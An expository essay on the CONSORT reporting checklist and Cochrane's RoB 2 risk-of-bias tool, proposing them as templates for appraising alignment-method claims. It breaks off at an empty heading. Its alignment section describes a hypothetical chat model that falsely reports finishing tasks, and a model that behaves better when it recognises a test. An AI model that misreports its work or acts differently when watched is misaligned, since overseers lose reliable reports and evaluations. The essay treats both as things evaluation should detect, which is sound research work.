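# Risk-of-bias tools and CONSORT reporting as templates for appraising alignment papers

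## What is the difference between reporting a study well and running it well?

Medical researchers use CONSORT and the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool to decide how far to believe a claim that a treatment works. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist of what a paper reporting a clinical trial must state. The risk-of-bias tool comes from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the trials on a medical question. Reviewers use the tool to judge whether something other than the treatment is likely to have pushed a trial's result in one direction. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, publish similar claims, that they applied a method and a behaviour changed. Whether the medical instruments could serve as templates for appraising those claims depends on what each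 instrument does, and people have often confused their purposes.

### What a randomised trial compares

Both instruments deal with the randomised trial, a study that assigns participants to treatments by chance. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new pill lowers blood pressure. It could compare people who take the pill with people who do not, but doctors choose whom to treat, and if they favour fitter patients, the treated group will do better even if the pill does nothing. Statisticians call this confounding, meaning that a third factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Assigning patients by coin toss prevents this. As Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, successful randomisation stops prognostic factors (those that predict the outcome, such as severity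 of illness) from influencing who gets which treatment, even if nobody has thought of them. The groups start with the same prospects on average, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment, chance, or a problem in how the trial was run.

Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, an earlier edition of the same chapter, distinguish bias, which is systematic error, from chance error by imagining many repeats of one study. Chance error makes the repeats give different results that are right on average, whereas bias makes the average wrong.

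Suppose a pill truly lowers blood pressure by 5 points more than a placebo, but the nurse taking the readings knows who got which and unintentionally skews them, adding 3 points to the pill's apparent benefit. Repeated trials would then show an average benefit of 8 points. If individual patients vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with 50 patients in each group has a standard error of 15 × √(2/50), or 3 points. A typical result is 8 with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14, which contains the true value. With 5,000 patients in each group, the standard error drops to 0.3 but the bias is still 3 points, so the typical interval runs from 7.4 to 8.6 and excludes the true value.

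We can know the 3 points only because the example is invented. In real studies, a flaw may inflate the effect, shrink it, or do no harm, and reviewers can seldom tell which has happened. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues preferred to speak of a *risk* of bias in a result.

### Before assignment and after it

Proper randomisation requires a random sequence of assignments (first patient pill, second patient placebo, and so on) and allocation concealment, which means hiding upcoming assignments from the people who enrol patients. In the current handbook chapter, Higgins and colleagues describe what happens when the sequence is posted on an open bulletin board. A doctor who sees that the next place is for the placebo can turn a very sick patient away, or delay enrolling her until a pill place comes up. The groups are then no longer comparable, even though the sequence is still random. *CONSORT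 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ways to conceal assignments: a central computer or telephone service, or sequentially numbered, opaque, sealed containers.

After treatments are assigned, blinding keeps specified people unaware of which treatment a participant received. The Lancet article *Blinding in randomised trials* (2002) distinguishes the groups who may need it: the participants, the investigators who care for them, and the assessors who collect the outcome data. If they know the treatment, a patient on the real pill may report feeling better, a doctor may give extra care to patients on placebo, and an assessor may score a borderline result generously. The article recommends placing more trust in results when at least the assessors were blind, unless the outcome, such as death, leaves little to interpret.

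Medical researchers confuse allocation concealment with blinding often enough that both the Lancet article and the Cochrane handbook warn against it. Investigators can conceal allocation in any randomised trial, but they cannot always blind patients, who generally know whether they have had surgery. A trial without concealment therefore has a defect that its investigators could have avoided, while a trial of surgery against tablets may be run as well as possible and still carry a risk of bias because patients know which treatment they received. In the 2017 chapter, Higgins and colleagues gave this as a reason to stop grading trials by "quality". Calling the surgical trial low quality would be unfair to the people who ran it.

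### What the paper states and what the researchers did

Readers use a reporting guideline such as CONSORT to check whether a paper states what the researchers did, and a risk-of-bias tool to judge whether what they did protects the result from bias. Both cover allocation concealment. The CONSORT item requires a description of the mechanism, so a paper meets it by reporting that the allocation sequence was posted on a bulletin board. The same trial fails the corresponding question in RoB 2, the current Cochrane tool, which is whether the concealment was adequate. CONSORT does not specify which methods are correct, and Hopewell and colleagues state that it is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument".

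A fully reported trial can still be biased. For example, a paper on a knee brace trial might report that the assignment list lay open on the reception desk, and that the physiotherapist who fitted the braces also scored the patients' recovery, knowing who had worn one. A reader using the CONSORT checklist would find nothing missing on these items, but one using RoB 2 would quickly find good reason to distrust the result, because the paper discloses these problems.

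A study can also be run well but reported badly. Imagine an antibiotic trial whose investigators report only that they "randomised" 400 patients and compared their recovery. They omit that a telephone service in another city held the allocation sequence, that the pharmacy supplied identical capsules, and that laboratory staff who never saw the group labels measured the infection. The result is sound, but readers can't tell that from the paper.

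The first CONSORT statement appeared in 1996, twelve years before Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. It grew out of two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, and was revised in 2001 and 2010. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram of how participants moved through the trial. Cochrane review groups long used a mix of their own methods to assess bias, many of them numerical scores. Savović, Weeks and colleagues (2014) report in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias* that work on a common tool began in 2005 with a three-day meeting in Cambridge. Cochrane published the tool in 2008 and updated it in 2011. RoB 2 replaced it in 2019, though Cochrane's *RoB 2* page says that authors updating an older review don't have to switch.

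By 1995 there were at least 25 scales and nine checklists for rating randomised trials, with between three and 57 items each. Higgins and colleagues noted in 2017 that many of these home-made methods were liable to confuse reporting with conduct. A trial often earned a point because the paper mentioned how patients were allocated, whether or not the method was any good. The handbook notes that one popular scale, which Jadad and colleagues devised for pain research, relies heavily on reporting and omits allocation concealment. The candid knee-brace paper could outscore the terse antibiotic one on such a scale.

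Reporting matters because an appraiser usually has little but the paper to go on, so bad reporting makes conduct hard to see. Good reporting and good conduct also seem to go together in practice. The 2017 chapter cites a 1995 study of trials in pregnancy and childbirth, which found that trials with inadequately concealed *or inadequately reported* allocation exaggerated benefits compared with trials that reported adequate concealment. Because the study grouped poor concealment with poor reporting, it doesn't show how much to discount a trial for poor reporting alone, but it does suggest that poor reporting is a reason for some doubt.

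When a paper omits details of its methods, an appraiser has to decide what to assume. The late Doug Altman, whom Hopewell and colleagues quote at the head of the CONSORT statement, thought that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done". RoB 2 nonetheless allows some inference. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator and the paper omits the details of randomisation, Higgins and colleagues accept "probably yes" as a reasonable answer to whether allocation was concealed. Brewer (2004), in the letter *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, called it dangerous to assume that investigators followed their protocol when the report does not show it, and asked at what point the assumption of good quality stops. The worry is fair, because the allowance favours investigators with a good reputation. Writing to the investigators is a partial remedy at best. The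 2017 handbook warned that direct questions tend to draw flattering answers and advised open ones, such as "How did you decide which intervention the next patient should get?"

### The parts of an alignment-method claim

An alignment method changes how a model is trained or run, with the aim of making it behave as intended. An alignment-method claim is the claim that a stated method changed a stated behaviour of a model, compared with a stated alternative. Its parts correspond fairly well to those of a trial. In another invented case, a team has a chat model that sometimes reports finishing a programming task when it has not, and the team claims to have trained most of this behaviour away.

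| Part of the claim | In the blood-pressure trial | In the alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The patients as they enrol | The chat model before any change |
| Method | The pill | Extra training that penalises false reports of success |
| Comparison model | Patients on placebo | A copy with the same amount of extra training but no penalty |
| Test | A blood-pressure reading after twelve weeks | 500 programming tasks that have no solution |
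| Judge | The nurse who takes the reading | A second model that reads each answer and marks it honest or false |
| Outcome | Average fall in blood pressure | Share of tasks on which the model falsely reports success |

A model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step to bring the model's outputs closer to what the trainers reward. A training run is the whole procedure, from the starting model to the finished one.

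Unlike a doctor, the team can copy the patient. Both runs begin from the same starting model, so the two arms are identical at the outset and there is no upcoming assignment for anyone to learn in advance. The team loses this advantage if it picks some other comparison, such as an older model from a different company, because the two models will then differ in many ways besides the method. The untouched starting model isn't an ideal comparison either, because any extra training might shift the behaviour a little, much as taking any pill might. The copy trained without the penalty therefore serves as the placebo.

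Chance can affect the result through the choice of tasks and through the random seed. Suppose the comparison model makes false reports on 150 of the 500 tasks and the trained model on 50, a fall from 30% to 10%. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, the 95% interval is about 5 points either side of that 20-point difference, so luck in the choice of tasks will not explain it. The random seed is the number that sets off a computer's stream of random choices, including the order in which training examples come up. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave differently. A team that trained one model of each kind has, in this respect, a trial with one patient per group. Training more models with new seeds would help with this, but testing on a further 5,000 tasks would not.

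Repeating a biased experiment only reproduces the error. One source of bias is overlap between the training data and the test. A held-out test uses tasks that the developers kept out of training. If the 500 tasks, or near copies of them, were in the training data, the model may have learned the right responses to those tasks and nothing more general about honesty. The judge is another source of bias, because if it can identify the trained model's answers, it may mark them more generously, as the nurse did. Blinding the judge means removing anything that reveals which model wrote an answer.

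Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has only a loose counterpart in medicine, perhaps a patient who takes her tablets faithfully because the clinic counts them. It differs from a failure of blinding because the model need only recognise that it is being tested, not which method it received. Five hundred programming tasks without a solution may look unlike ordinary work. If the extra training made the model better at spotting such tasks, and more careful when it spots them, false reports would become less common in the test but continue in ordinary use. Publishing every task, every seed and the judge's full instructions would not make the 20-point difference more trustworthy, but it would let readers consider whether a model would take the tasks for real work.

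## How does Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool reach a judgement?

A reviewer uses RoB 2 to reach one of three judgements about a trial result: low risk of bias, some concerns, or high risk of bias. The tool has five domains, each covering one way bias can enter a result. In each domain, the reviewer answers a few mostly factual "signalling questions". A decision tree, which the developers call an algorithm, turns the answers into a proposed judgement, which the reviewer accepts or overrides. The five domain judgements then lead to an overall one. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019) set out the whole procedure in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, and the developers' website, *RoB 2 tool*, still lists the August 2019 version as current.

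### One result at a time

An unblinded trial of a new painkiller can give a reliable count of deaths but doubtful pain scores. A reviewer using RoB 2 therefore judges one result at a time, and first records the treatments compared, the outcome and the exact figure. A review that uses three results from a trial needs three assessments. Reviewers seldom have time to assess every result, and Higgins and colleagues warn them in the handbook not to choose results based on the judgements they expect.

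The reviewer also has to specify the effect of interest, because patients do not always take the treatment they are assigned. The effect of assignment, or intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between the assigned groups, whether or not people took the treatment. The effect of adhering, or per-protocol effect, is the difference the treatment makes when people follow the protocol. A health ministry deciding whether to offer a screening programme needs the effect of assignment, since some of the people it invites will not turn up, while someone deciding whether to go for screening wants the effect of adhering. The two effects can differ considerably. In START, a trial of immediate against deferred drug treatment for HIV, 30% of the deferred group started the drugs earlier than the protocol specified.

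Estimating the effect of adhering by leaving out everyone who did not adhere brings back the confounding that randomisation removed. Suppose a trial tests an exercise programme that has no effect on back pain. Each group has 60 fit patients, 70% of whom recover, and 40 frail patients, 30% of whom recover. That makes 54 recoveries in each group (42 fit patients and 12 frail ones), so comparing the full groups correctly shows no effect. If 20 of the frail patients in the exercise group give up and are left out, 48 of the remaining 80 recover. The programme then appears to help, because 60% of its patients recover compared with 54% in the other group.

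Statisticians have better methods for this, but these require strong assumptions and few published trials use them. The tool's developers therefore expect most reviews to estimate the effect of assignment.

### The five domains

The domain on the randomisation process has three questions: whether the sequence was random, whether the investigators concealed it, and whether differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem with the randomisation. If a paper's only detail is that the trial was "randomised", the reviewer answers "no information" on the sequence. In the short version of the tool, Higgins and colleagues class alternating between treatments, or assigning them by date of birth, as not random. Chance produces some statistically significant differences between the groups at the start, so a few of these do not suggest a problem. Groups that are far more alike than chance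 would allow are suspicious, as are group sizes far from the intended ratio.

Deviations from intended interventions are departures from the treatment specified in the protocol, and the questions in this domain depend on the effect of interest. A reviewer interested in the effect of assignment looks for deviations that arose because of the trial itself. For example, a patient might hear about a promising new treatment while giving consent, feel unlucky to be assigned to the comparison group, and get the treatment elsewhere. Forgetting to take tablets does not count, since patients also do that outside trials. The reviewer then considers whether the deviations probably affected the outcome, whether they were balanced between the groups, and whether the investigators analysed all patients in their original groups. A trial in which everybody knew which treatment each patient received can be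 rated low risk in this domain, whereas many users of the older Cochrane tool would have rated it high.

Missing outcome data cause bias when the reason a patient's data are missing is related to how the patient fared. In schizophrenia trials, people whose symptoms continue are more likely to drop out, so a group that loses many patients can look healthier than it is. The reviewer first asks whether the investigators have data for all or nearly all participants. For a measurement such as blood pressure, data from 95% of participants are often enough. For a yes-or-no outcome, how much is enough depends on the number of events. Ten missing patients could overturn a comparison of six deaths with twelve, but not one of 300 with 400. Values the investigators filled in by calculation count as missing.

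Bias in selection of the reported result arises when investigators choose among several analyses of the same outcome after seeing the results. For example, they might measure depression on two scales, analyse each as both a final score and a change from the start, and publish only the most flattering of the four results. The reviewer looks for an analysis plan that the investigators completed before they could see outcome data by group, and compares it with the paper. If the investigators also measured anxiety but published nothing about it, the omission doesn't make the depression result more biased, but it distorts any review of anxiety, and reviewers deal with it when they consider the whole body of trials.

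The remaining domain, measurement of the outcome, covers errors in how the investigators obtained the data, including errors by an assessor who knows which treatment a participant received. Reviewers must complete all five domains and may not add a sixth. Studies have linked a trial's funding source with its results, but the developers left funding out because they expected any bias from such features to arise through the five domains. For example, a sponsor could get a good result by having the most favourable analysis published, which one of the five domains already covers.

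### Answers and judgements

A reviewer can answer a signalling question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. "Yes" and "probably yes" have the same effect on the judgement, but the choice between them shows readers whether the reviewer had firm evidence or made an inference. Reviewers support their answers with short quotations from the trial's documents where they can. In the domains on missing data and measurement, an extra question separates "some concerns" from "high risk". Reviewers first consider whether something *could* have biased the result, then whether it is *likely* to have done so.

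When a paper lacks the information needed to answer a question, the effect on the judgement depends on the question. "No information" counts as no sign of a problem if the question is whether there are signs of one, but it is a reason for concern if the question is about something any paper should report, such as how many patients dropped out.

The judgement is about material bias, meaning bias big enough to affect the conclusions someone could draw from the study. A reviewer who finds the proposed judgement too harsh or too lenient can change it but must write down why. Reviewers can also record the direction of the bias, though Higgins and colleagues tell them to leave that space blank if they would only be guessing.

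### The measurement domain, worked through

Suppose that investigators repeat the knee-brace trial described earlier, with a better assignment procedure. A telephone service now assigns 120 patients to a brace or to no brace. After twelve weeks the physiotherapist who fitted the braces examines every patient and scores the knee from 0 to 100, knowing who wore one. The brace group scores 8 points higher on average. To judge how the investigators measured that result, the reviewer has up to five questions to answer, here in slightly simpler words than the tool's:

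- 4.1: Was the method of measuring the outcome unsuitable?
- 4.2: Could the measurement have differed between the groups?
- 4.3: Did the assessors know which treatment each participant received?
- 4.4: Could this knowledge have influenced their assessment?
- 4.5: Is it likely that it did?

The scale is established and can detect improvements of a plausible size, so the answer to 4.1 is no. The question covers only how the investigators measured the outcome they chose, not whether they should have studied something else, such as return to work. Every patient had the same examination at the same time, so the answer to 4.2 is also no. It would be yes if the brace patients had come in every week for adjustments and the physiotherapist had recorded problems at those visits, since more visits give more chances to find them.

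The physiotherapist knew who had a brace, so the answer to 4.3 is yes. Examining a knee takes some judgement, so the answer to 4.4 is also yes. For 4.5, Higgins and colleagues direct reviewers to the assessor's beliefs, the assessor's part in the patients' care, and the comparison treatment. This physiotherapist delivered the treatment and presumably hopes it works, and the comparison group got no treatment, so few people would expect the two groups to do equally well. The reviewer answers "probably yes", and the algorithm gives high risk of bias.

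The table shows the main branches. "Yes" includes "probably yes", "no" includes "probably no", and a dash means the answer makes no difference or the reviewer skips the question.

| 4.1 Unsuitable? | 4.2 Differed? | 4.3 Knew? | 4.4 Could influence? | 4.5 Likely to? | Proposed judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No or no information | No | No | – | – | Low |
| No or no information | No | Yes or no information | No | – | Low |
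| No or no information | No | Yes or no information | Yes or no information | No | Some concerns |
| No or no information | No | Yes or no information | Yes or no information | Yes or no information | High |
| Yes | – | – | – | – | High |
| – | Yes | – | – | – | High |

If the reviewer has no information on question 4.2, a result that would otherwise be at low risk moves to "some concerns", and the other judgements do not change.

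Fairly small changes to the trial would put it in a different row. If the assessor did not know who had which treatment, the result would be at low risk of bias. It would also be at low risk if a machine measured how far the knee bends, even if the physiotherapist who switched it on knew the treatments, because she would have nothing to interpret. If the assessor were a physiotherapist from another hospital who could see who had a brace but had no stake in braces, the result would probably be rated "some concerns".

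If the patients rated their own pain, they would be the assessors. They know whether they wore a brace, so the result would raise at least some concerns, even if the interviewer giving the questionnaire did not know. Higgins and colleagues also single out outcomes that a carer decides, such as the day of discharge from hospital. The date is not in dispute, but a doctor who believes in the treatment may send the patients who received it home sooner.

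Poor reporting can lead to a judgement of high risk. If the paper contains nothing on who examined the knees, and the reviewer has no reasonable basis for an inference, "no information" at 4.3 has the same effect as "yes". The same is true at 4.4 and 4.5. A reviewer can avoid this by answering "probably no" where the circumstances justify it, so the judgement depends a good deal on how willing the reviewer is to infer.

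For the overall judgement the reviewer needs the other four domains. Suppose they come out as follows.

| Domain | What the reviewer finds | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | A telephone service held the sequence, and the groups were similar at the start | Low |
| Deviations from intended interventions | Patients knew their treatment, but the trial itself led nobody to change it, and the investigators analysed everyone in the original groups | Low |
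| Missing outcome data | Scores for 117 of the 120 patients | Low |
| Measurement of the outcome | The physiotherapist who fitted the braces scored the knees | High |
| Selection of the reported result | No analysis plan is available, though nothing suggests that the investigators picked this score | Some concerns |

The overall judgement can be no better than the worst domain, so the 8-point result is at high risk of bias. If a colleague who did not know the treatments had scored the knees, the worst domain would be the selection of the result, and the overall judgement would be "some concerns". Reviewers may also judge a result to be at "high" risk overall if several domains are rated "some concerns" and together these substantially lower confidence in the result. Higgins and colleagues do not specify how many domains this takes.

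None of this changes the 8 points, because the tool does not correct for bias. Its developers recommend that reviewers who pool several trials group them by overall judgement, so that readers can see whether the benefit remains in the trials at low risk of bias.

### Why reviewers should not add up points

If a trial earned one point for each domain not at high risk, the knee-brace trial would score four out of five. But the domain it fails concerns the person who produced every number in the result, and careful randomisation cannot correct any bias in those numbers. The worst-domain rule prevents strengths in one part of a trial from cancelling a serious flaw in another, as they can when points are added.

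Scales also give points for things that have little to do with bias. *Quality of studies included*, a University of Helsinki page that draws on an older edition of the Cochrane handbook, gives the example of a power calculation, which investigators use to work out how many patients they need. A trial without one may be too small, but that leads to chance error, not bias. The same page cites a 1999 comparison by Jüni and colleagues, which did much to discredit summed scores.

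Jüni and colleagues took 17 trials that compared a newer form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the standard form in patients recovering from surgery. They rated every trial on 25 quality scales, used each scale to divide the trials into high and low quality, and pooled the results of each group. With one scale, the risk of a clot in the high-quality trials was 0.63 times as high with the newer form as with the standard one (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90), a clear advantage. Other scales gave higher ratios, up to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21), which is compatible with no advantage. The choice of scale could therefore have determined whether a reviewer who relied only on high-quality trials recommended the newer form.

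The total scores had no significant association with the size of the benefit either, but one individual feature did. Trials whose outcome assessors knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated the benefit by 35% on average, with an interval from 1% to 57%. All 17 trials tested the same treatment, so the 35% may not apply to other fields. The disagreement between scales is harder to dismiss, because every scale was applied to the same trials.

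### Do reviewers agree with each other?

RoB 2's developers hoped that signalling questions and algorithms would bring reviewers closer together, since studies of the older tool had found only moderate agreement. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

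Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when raters agree less often than chance would predict. If chance would produce 40% agreement and raters agree 50% of the time, kappa is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17.

The first results showed poor agreement between raters. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters independently apply the tool to the main outcome of each of 70 randomly chosen trials. Kappa for the overall judgement was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24). Among the domains, agreement was highest on the randomisation process, with a kappa of 0.45. For deviations from intended interventions, kappa was 0.04 when raters assessed the effect of assignment, which is indistinguishable from chance, and 0.21 when they assessed the effect of adherence. The other three domains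 had kappas between 0.22 and 0.30.

These raters had substantial experience of systematic reviews and spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome, so haste or ignorance of trial methods is unlikely to be the main explanation. They blamed the new terminology, the wording of the questions, changes from the older tool, and their own lack of knowledge about the diseases and treatments. The last problem would be hard to fix by rewriting the tool, because a reviewer who knows nothing about knee braces can hardly tell how strongly physiotherapists believe in them.

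*Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2) improved* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that dealt with the problem by settling such matters in advance. Four raters assessed 80 results from 16 trials for a Cochrane review of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five studies, their kappa for the overall judgement was −0.15. They then wrote an implementation document with instructions for answering each signalling question for this disease and treatment. With the document, kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five studies and 0.42 on the other eleven, and the average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

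Agreement improved greatly, from −0.15 to 0.42, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the document. By then the same raters had practised together and discussed their disagreements, the eleven later studies may have been easier, and there was no second team working without a document. Preparation also took about 40 hours, and a team reviewing another disease would have to write a new document. Nor does higher agreement show that the judgements were accurate, because raters who follow the same mistaken instruction will agree perfectly. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from matters that a team can settle beforehand, so a developer who borrows RoB 2's structure for another field should expect to need similar instructions.

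### A simpler rival

Wang, Keitz and colleagues argued in *Development of ROBUST-RCT* (BMJ, 2025) that RoB 2 had become too complex for its users. They expected the junior team members who often do the assessments to struggle with domains of up to seven questions and with phrases such as deviations "that arose because of the trial context". They cautiously linked this complexity to low agreement between raters, limited use outside Cochrane, and frequent misuse. Minozzi and colleagues (2022) found independent evidence of misuse, in that many reviews gave one RoB 2 judgement to a whole study instead of judging each outcome. Lower-quality reviews did so more often.

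Their alternative has six core items and eight optional ones. Clarity Research's *Risk Of Bias instrument for Use in Systematic reviews-for Randomised Controlled Trials*, the instrument's web page, lists the core items as random sequence generation, allocation concealment, blinding of participants, blinding of healthcare providers, blinding of outcome assessors, and outcome data not included in the analysis. For each item, the reviewer first records what happened, such as whether participants were blinded, and then judges the resulting risk of bias on a scale from "definitely low" to "definitely high". For the first five items, a team can have junior members do the recording and someone experienced do the judging.

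Wang and colleagues chose the core items partly for how easily a non-expert could judge them. They watched 15 junior reviewers apply drafts to difficult trials. When four of the first five made mistakes on an item about intention-to-treat analysis, the panel dropped it from the core list and widened the item on missing data to cover part of it. After that, the junior reviewers consistently gave the answers that two of the developers had agreed on. This is encouraging, but each reviewer assessed only one trial, in a session run by one of the developers, so it does not show what kappa four independent raters would reach on 70 trials, the test on which RoB 2 did badly.

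Jonathan Sterne, one of RoB 2's lead developers, responded to ROBUST-RCT in a talk to Cochrane's bias methods group. He called the new instrument a "backwards step" in his slides, *Assessing risk of bias in randomized trials* (Sterne, 2025). His main example was the item on blinding of participants. Its second step requires a reviewer to consider whether the two groups had different expectations, whether expectations could affect the outcome, whether the comparison treatment was active, and how easily participants could have obtained other treatments. RoB 2 has separate questions and a decision tree for these matters, while users of ROBUST-RCT weigh them all in one judgement. Sterne seems right that the item is less simple than it looks.

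He also argued that the new instrument would make reviewers find bias where there is none. In one trial he described, 40% of heart patients assigned to conservative treatment later had a procedure to open their arteries. These procedures fit ROBUST-RCT's definition of a co-intervention, an additional treatment that could affect the outcome. But if reviewers want to know the effect of starting with conservative treatment, the later procedures are part of that effect. Estimating the effect of never having the procedure requires a different analysis of the same trial.

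Sterne also objected to how ROBUST-RCT handles missing data. A review team can set percentages of missing data at which the risk becomes high, but he saw no meaningful way to choose them, since bias depends on why the data are missing. Wang and colleagues offer a second approach that partly answers this objection, in which the team recalculates the pooled result under pessimistic assumptions about the missing patients. Sterne added that measurement can go wrong for reasons other than the assessor knowing the treatment. He also pointed out that the tool gives no overall judgement, which reviewers need for GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence. Finally, he doubted that teams would use the optional items consistently. Those items had already prompted a letter to the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, which Wang and Guyatt (2025) answered in *Response to the letter ‘Balancing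 methodological rigor and simplicity in ROBUST-RCT’*.

Most of these arguments concern whether a judgement is correct, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether ordinary reviewers can reach one reliably. Both sides could be right. Leaving out the hardest questions may well improve agreement, but it misses some biases, and RoB 2's fuller list is of limited use if experienced raters answer it differently. Sterne did announce one change relevant to the complaint. The next version of RoB 2 will use the term "protocol deviations" instead of "deviations from intended intervention" for the domain in which Minozzi's raters agreed no better than chance.

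## What does CONSORT ask a trial report to say, and has it improved reports?

CONSORT 2025 follows the order of a journal article, from the title to the limitations. It has 30 items, ten of which have more than one part, for a total of 42 entries. Authors may address the items anywhere in the paper and can put longer descriptions of their methods in online supplements. The list suits the most common kind of trial, in which two groups receive different treatments at the same time. Extensions cover other designs, such as cluster trials, which randomise whole schools or hospitals.

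When Hopewell and colleagues updated the 2010 version of CONSORT, they added seven items, revised three and deleted one. The new items cover data sharing, the authors' conflicts of interest, patients' role in planning the trial, which sites and staff could deliver the treatment, how the investigators looked for harms, which patients each analysis includes, and what treatment patients actually received. The revised items concern access to the analysis plan, changes after the trial began, and the number of patients behind each result. The deleted item, on whether the findings apply to other patients, is now part of the item on limitations. A new open-science section near the front groups registration, the protocol and analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest.

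### Items that help a reader decide whether to believe a result

Item 14 covers the outcomes investigators specified in advance. Besides naming an outcome, such as knee pain, authors have to give the measurement (a pain score from 0 to 100, say), the value they analysed (the final score or the change from the start), how they summarised it for each group (a mean, or the proportion of patients who improved), and when they took the measurement.

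Each choice increases the number of results investigators can pick from. With two pain scales, two forms of analysis, two summaries and three time points, they have 24. If the treatment does nothing and the 24 results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Real results aren't independent, since a patient who does well on one pain scale will usually do well on the other. The true chance is therefore lower than 71%, but still far above 5%.

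Three other items let a reader check whether the investigators chose their outcome before they saw the data. Authors should give the registry number and registration date (item 2), say where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan (item 3), and list important changes to the trial, with reasons, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses (item 10). Registering a trial after the last patient's final visit does little to stop investigators from choosing an outcome to suit the data, and readers can spot late registration from the date.

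Three items cover randomisation. A report should state who generated the sequence and how (17a), any restrictions on it (17b), how it was concealed (18), and whether the staff who enrolled patients could see it (19). The restrictions matter because they can make assignments predictable. Many trials randomise in blocks to keep the groups the same size, for example by assigning two of every four patients to each treatment. In an unblinded trial, a doctor who knows the block size and has seen the first three assignments can work out the fourth, even if it is in a sealed envelope.

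To report blinding, authors should state who did not know the treatment assignments, such as participants, care providers, outcome assessors or data analysts (item 20a), and how these people were kept from knowing, including how similar the treatments were (item 20b). Calling a trial "double-blind" is not enough, because readers disagree about whom the term covers.

CONSORT also asks authors to define who is in each analysis and in which group (21b), and to explain how they handled missing data (21c). For each main outcome, they give the number of patients analysed, the number with data, the result in each group, and the size of the effect with a measure of its precision (26). For yes-or-no outcomes, they give the effect in both absolute and relative terms, because the relative effect alone can make a small benefit sound large. A drug that cuts the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in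 1,000 halves the risk, but it spares one patient in 1,000.

CONSORT has separate items on harms for methods (15) and results (27). Suppose investigators in a trial of one sleeping pill record dizziness only when patients mention it, and find four cases among 200 people. In a trial of another pill, investigators ask every patient each week and find 40. The first pill looks much safer, and a reader can discount the difference only if both papers describe how the investigators checked for dizziness.

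Under item 4, authors state where and how others can get de-identified data on individual patients, the statistical code and other materials. With these, a sceptical reader can put excluded patients back and rerun the analysis, though the item does not require anyone to share data. Item 5 covers the funders, their role in the trial, and the authors' financial and other interests. RoB 2 has no domain for any of this, so readers who think it matters depend on the report.

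### A flow diagram with numbers in it

The flow diagram shows how many people remained in the trial at each stage and why the others left. The official template, *CONSORT 2025 Flow Diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has boxes for enrolment, allocation, follow-up and analysis.

Take an invented trial of a tablet to help people stop smoking. The investigators assess 1,500 smokers and exclude 700 of them: 430 do not meet the criteria, 210 decline and 60 have other reasons. They randomise the remaining 800. The rest of the diagram looks like this:

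| Box | Tablet | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated to the treatment | 400 | 400 |
| Did not receive it | 12 | 4 |
| Discontinued it | 36 | 12 |
| Lost to follow-up for the primary outcome | 72 | 24 |
| Excluded from the analysis (never started or discontinued) | 48 | 16 |
| Analysed for the primary outcome | 280 | 360 |

According to the abstract, 40% of the tablet group had stopped smoking after six months, compared with 30% of the placebo group. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. Nothing in the abstract would make a reader suspicious.

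The diagram would show that the result leaves out 120 of the 400 people assigned to the tablet, but only 40 of the 400 assigned to placebo. The 40% quit rate on the tablet is 112 people out of 280, and the 30% rate on placebo is 108 out of 360. If everyone missing from the analysis was still smoking, the rates in the full groups are 28% and 27%, and the benefit almost disappears. If the missing people quit as often as the others in their group, the 10-point difference remains. The diagram doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth, though the investigators' reasons for each loss may help. If most of the people who stopped taking the tablet did so because of nausea, it would be optimistic to assume that they quit smoking at the same rate as everyone else.

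The investigators excluded the 700 smokers before randomisation, so these exclusions cannot make the two groups differ. They do limit which smokers the result applies to, especially if the 210 who declined were the least keen to stop.

### How the list was made

Hopewell and colleagues started from the 2010 checklist and reviewed published comments on it. They also built a database of research on reporting and bias, and took suggestions from the leaders of extensions on harms, outcomes and treatments other than drugs. They put the resulting list of possible changes to a Delphi survey, in which participants rated over several rounds, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that each item belonged in the checklist. The first round had 317 respondents and the third had 290. Participants included 198 statisticians, methodologists and epidemiologists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives,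 and some people had more than one role.

Thirty invited experts then discussed the results at a two-day online meeting in March 2023. When they disagreed, the organisers held anonymous polls, which were advisory and had no threshold for consensus. The executive group settled the wording in Oxford the following month, sent the draft to the meeting's participants, and revised it again. The new version came out in April 2025.

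This process carefully collects informed opinion about what a paper should contain. But none of its steps measured whether two readers would agree that a given paper meets a given item, which matters once someone uses the list to score papers.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

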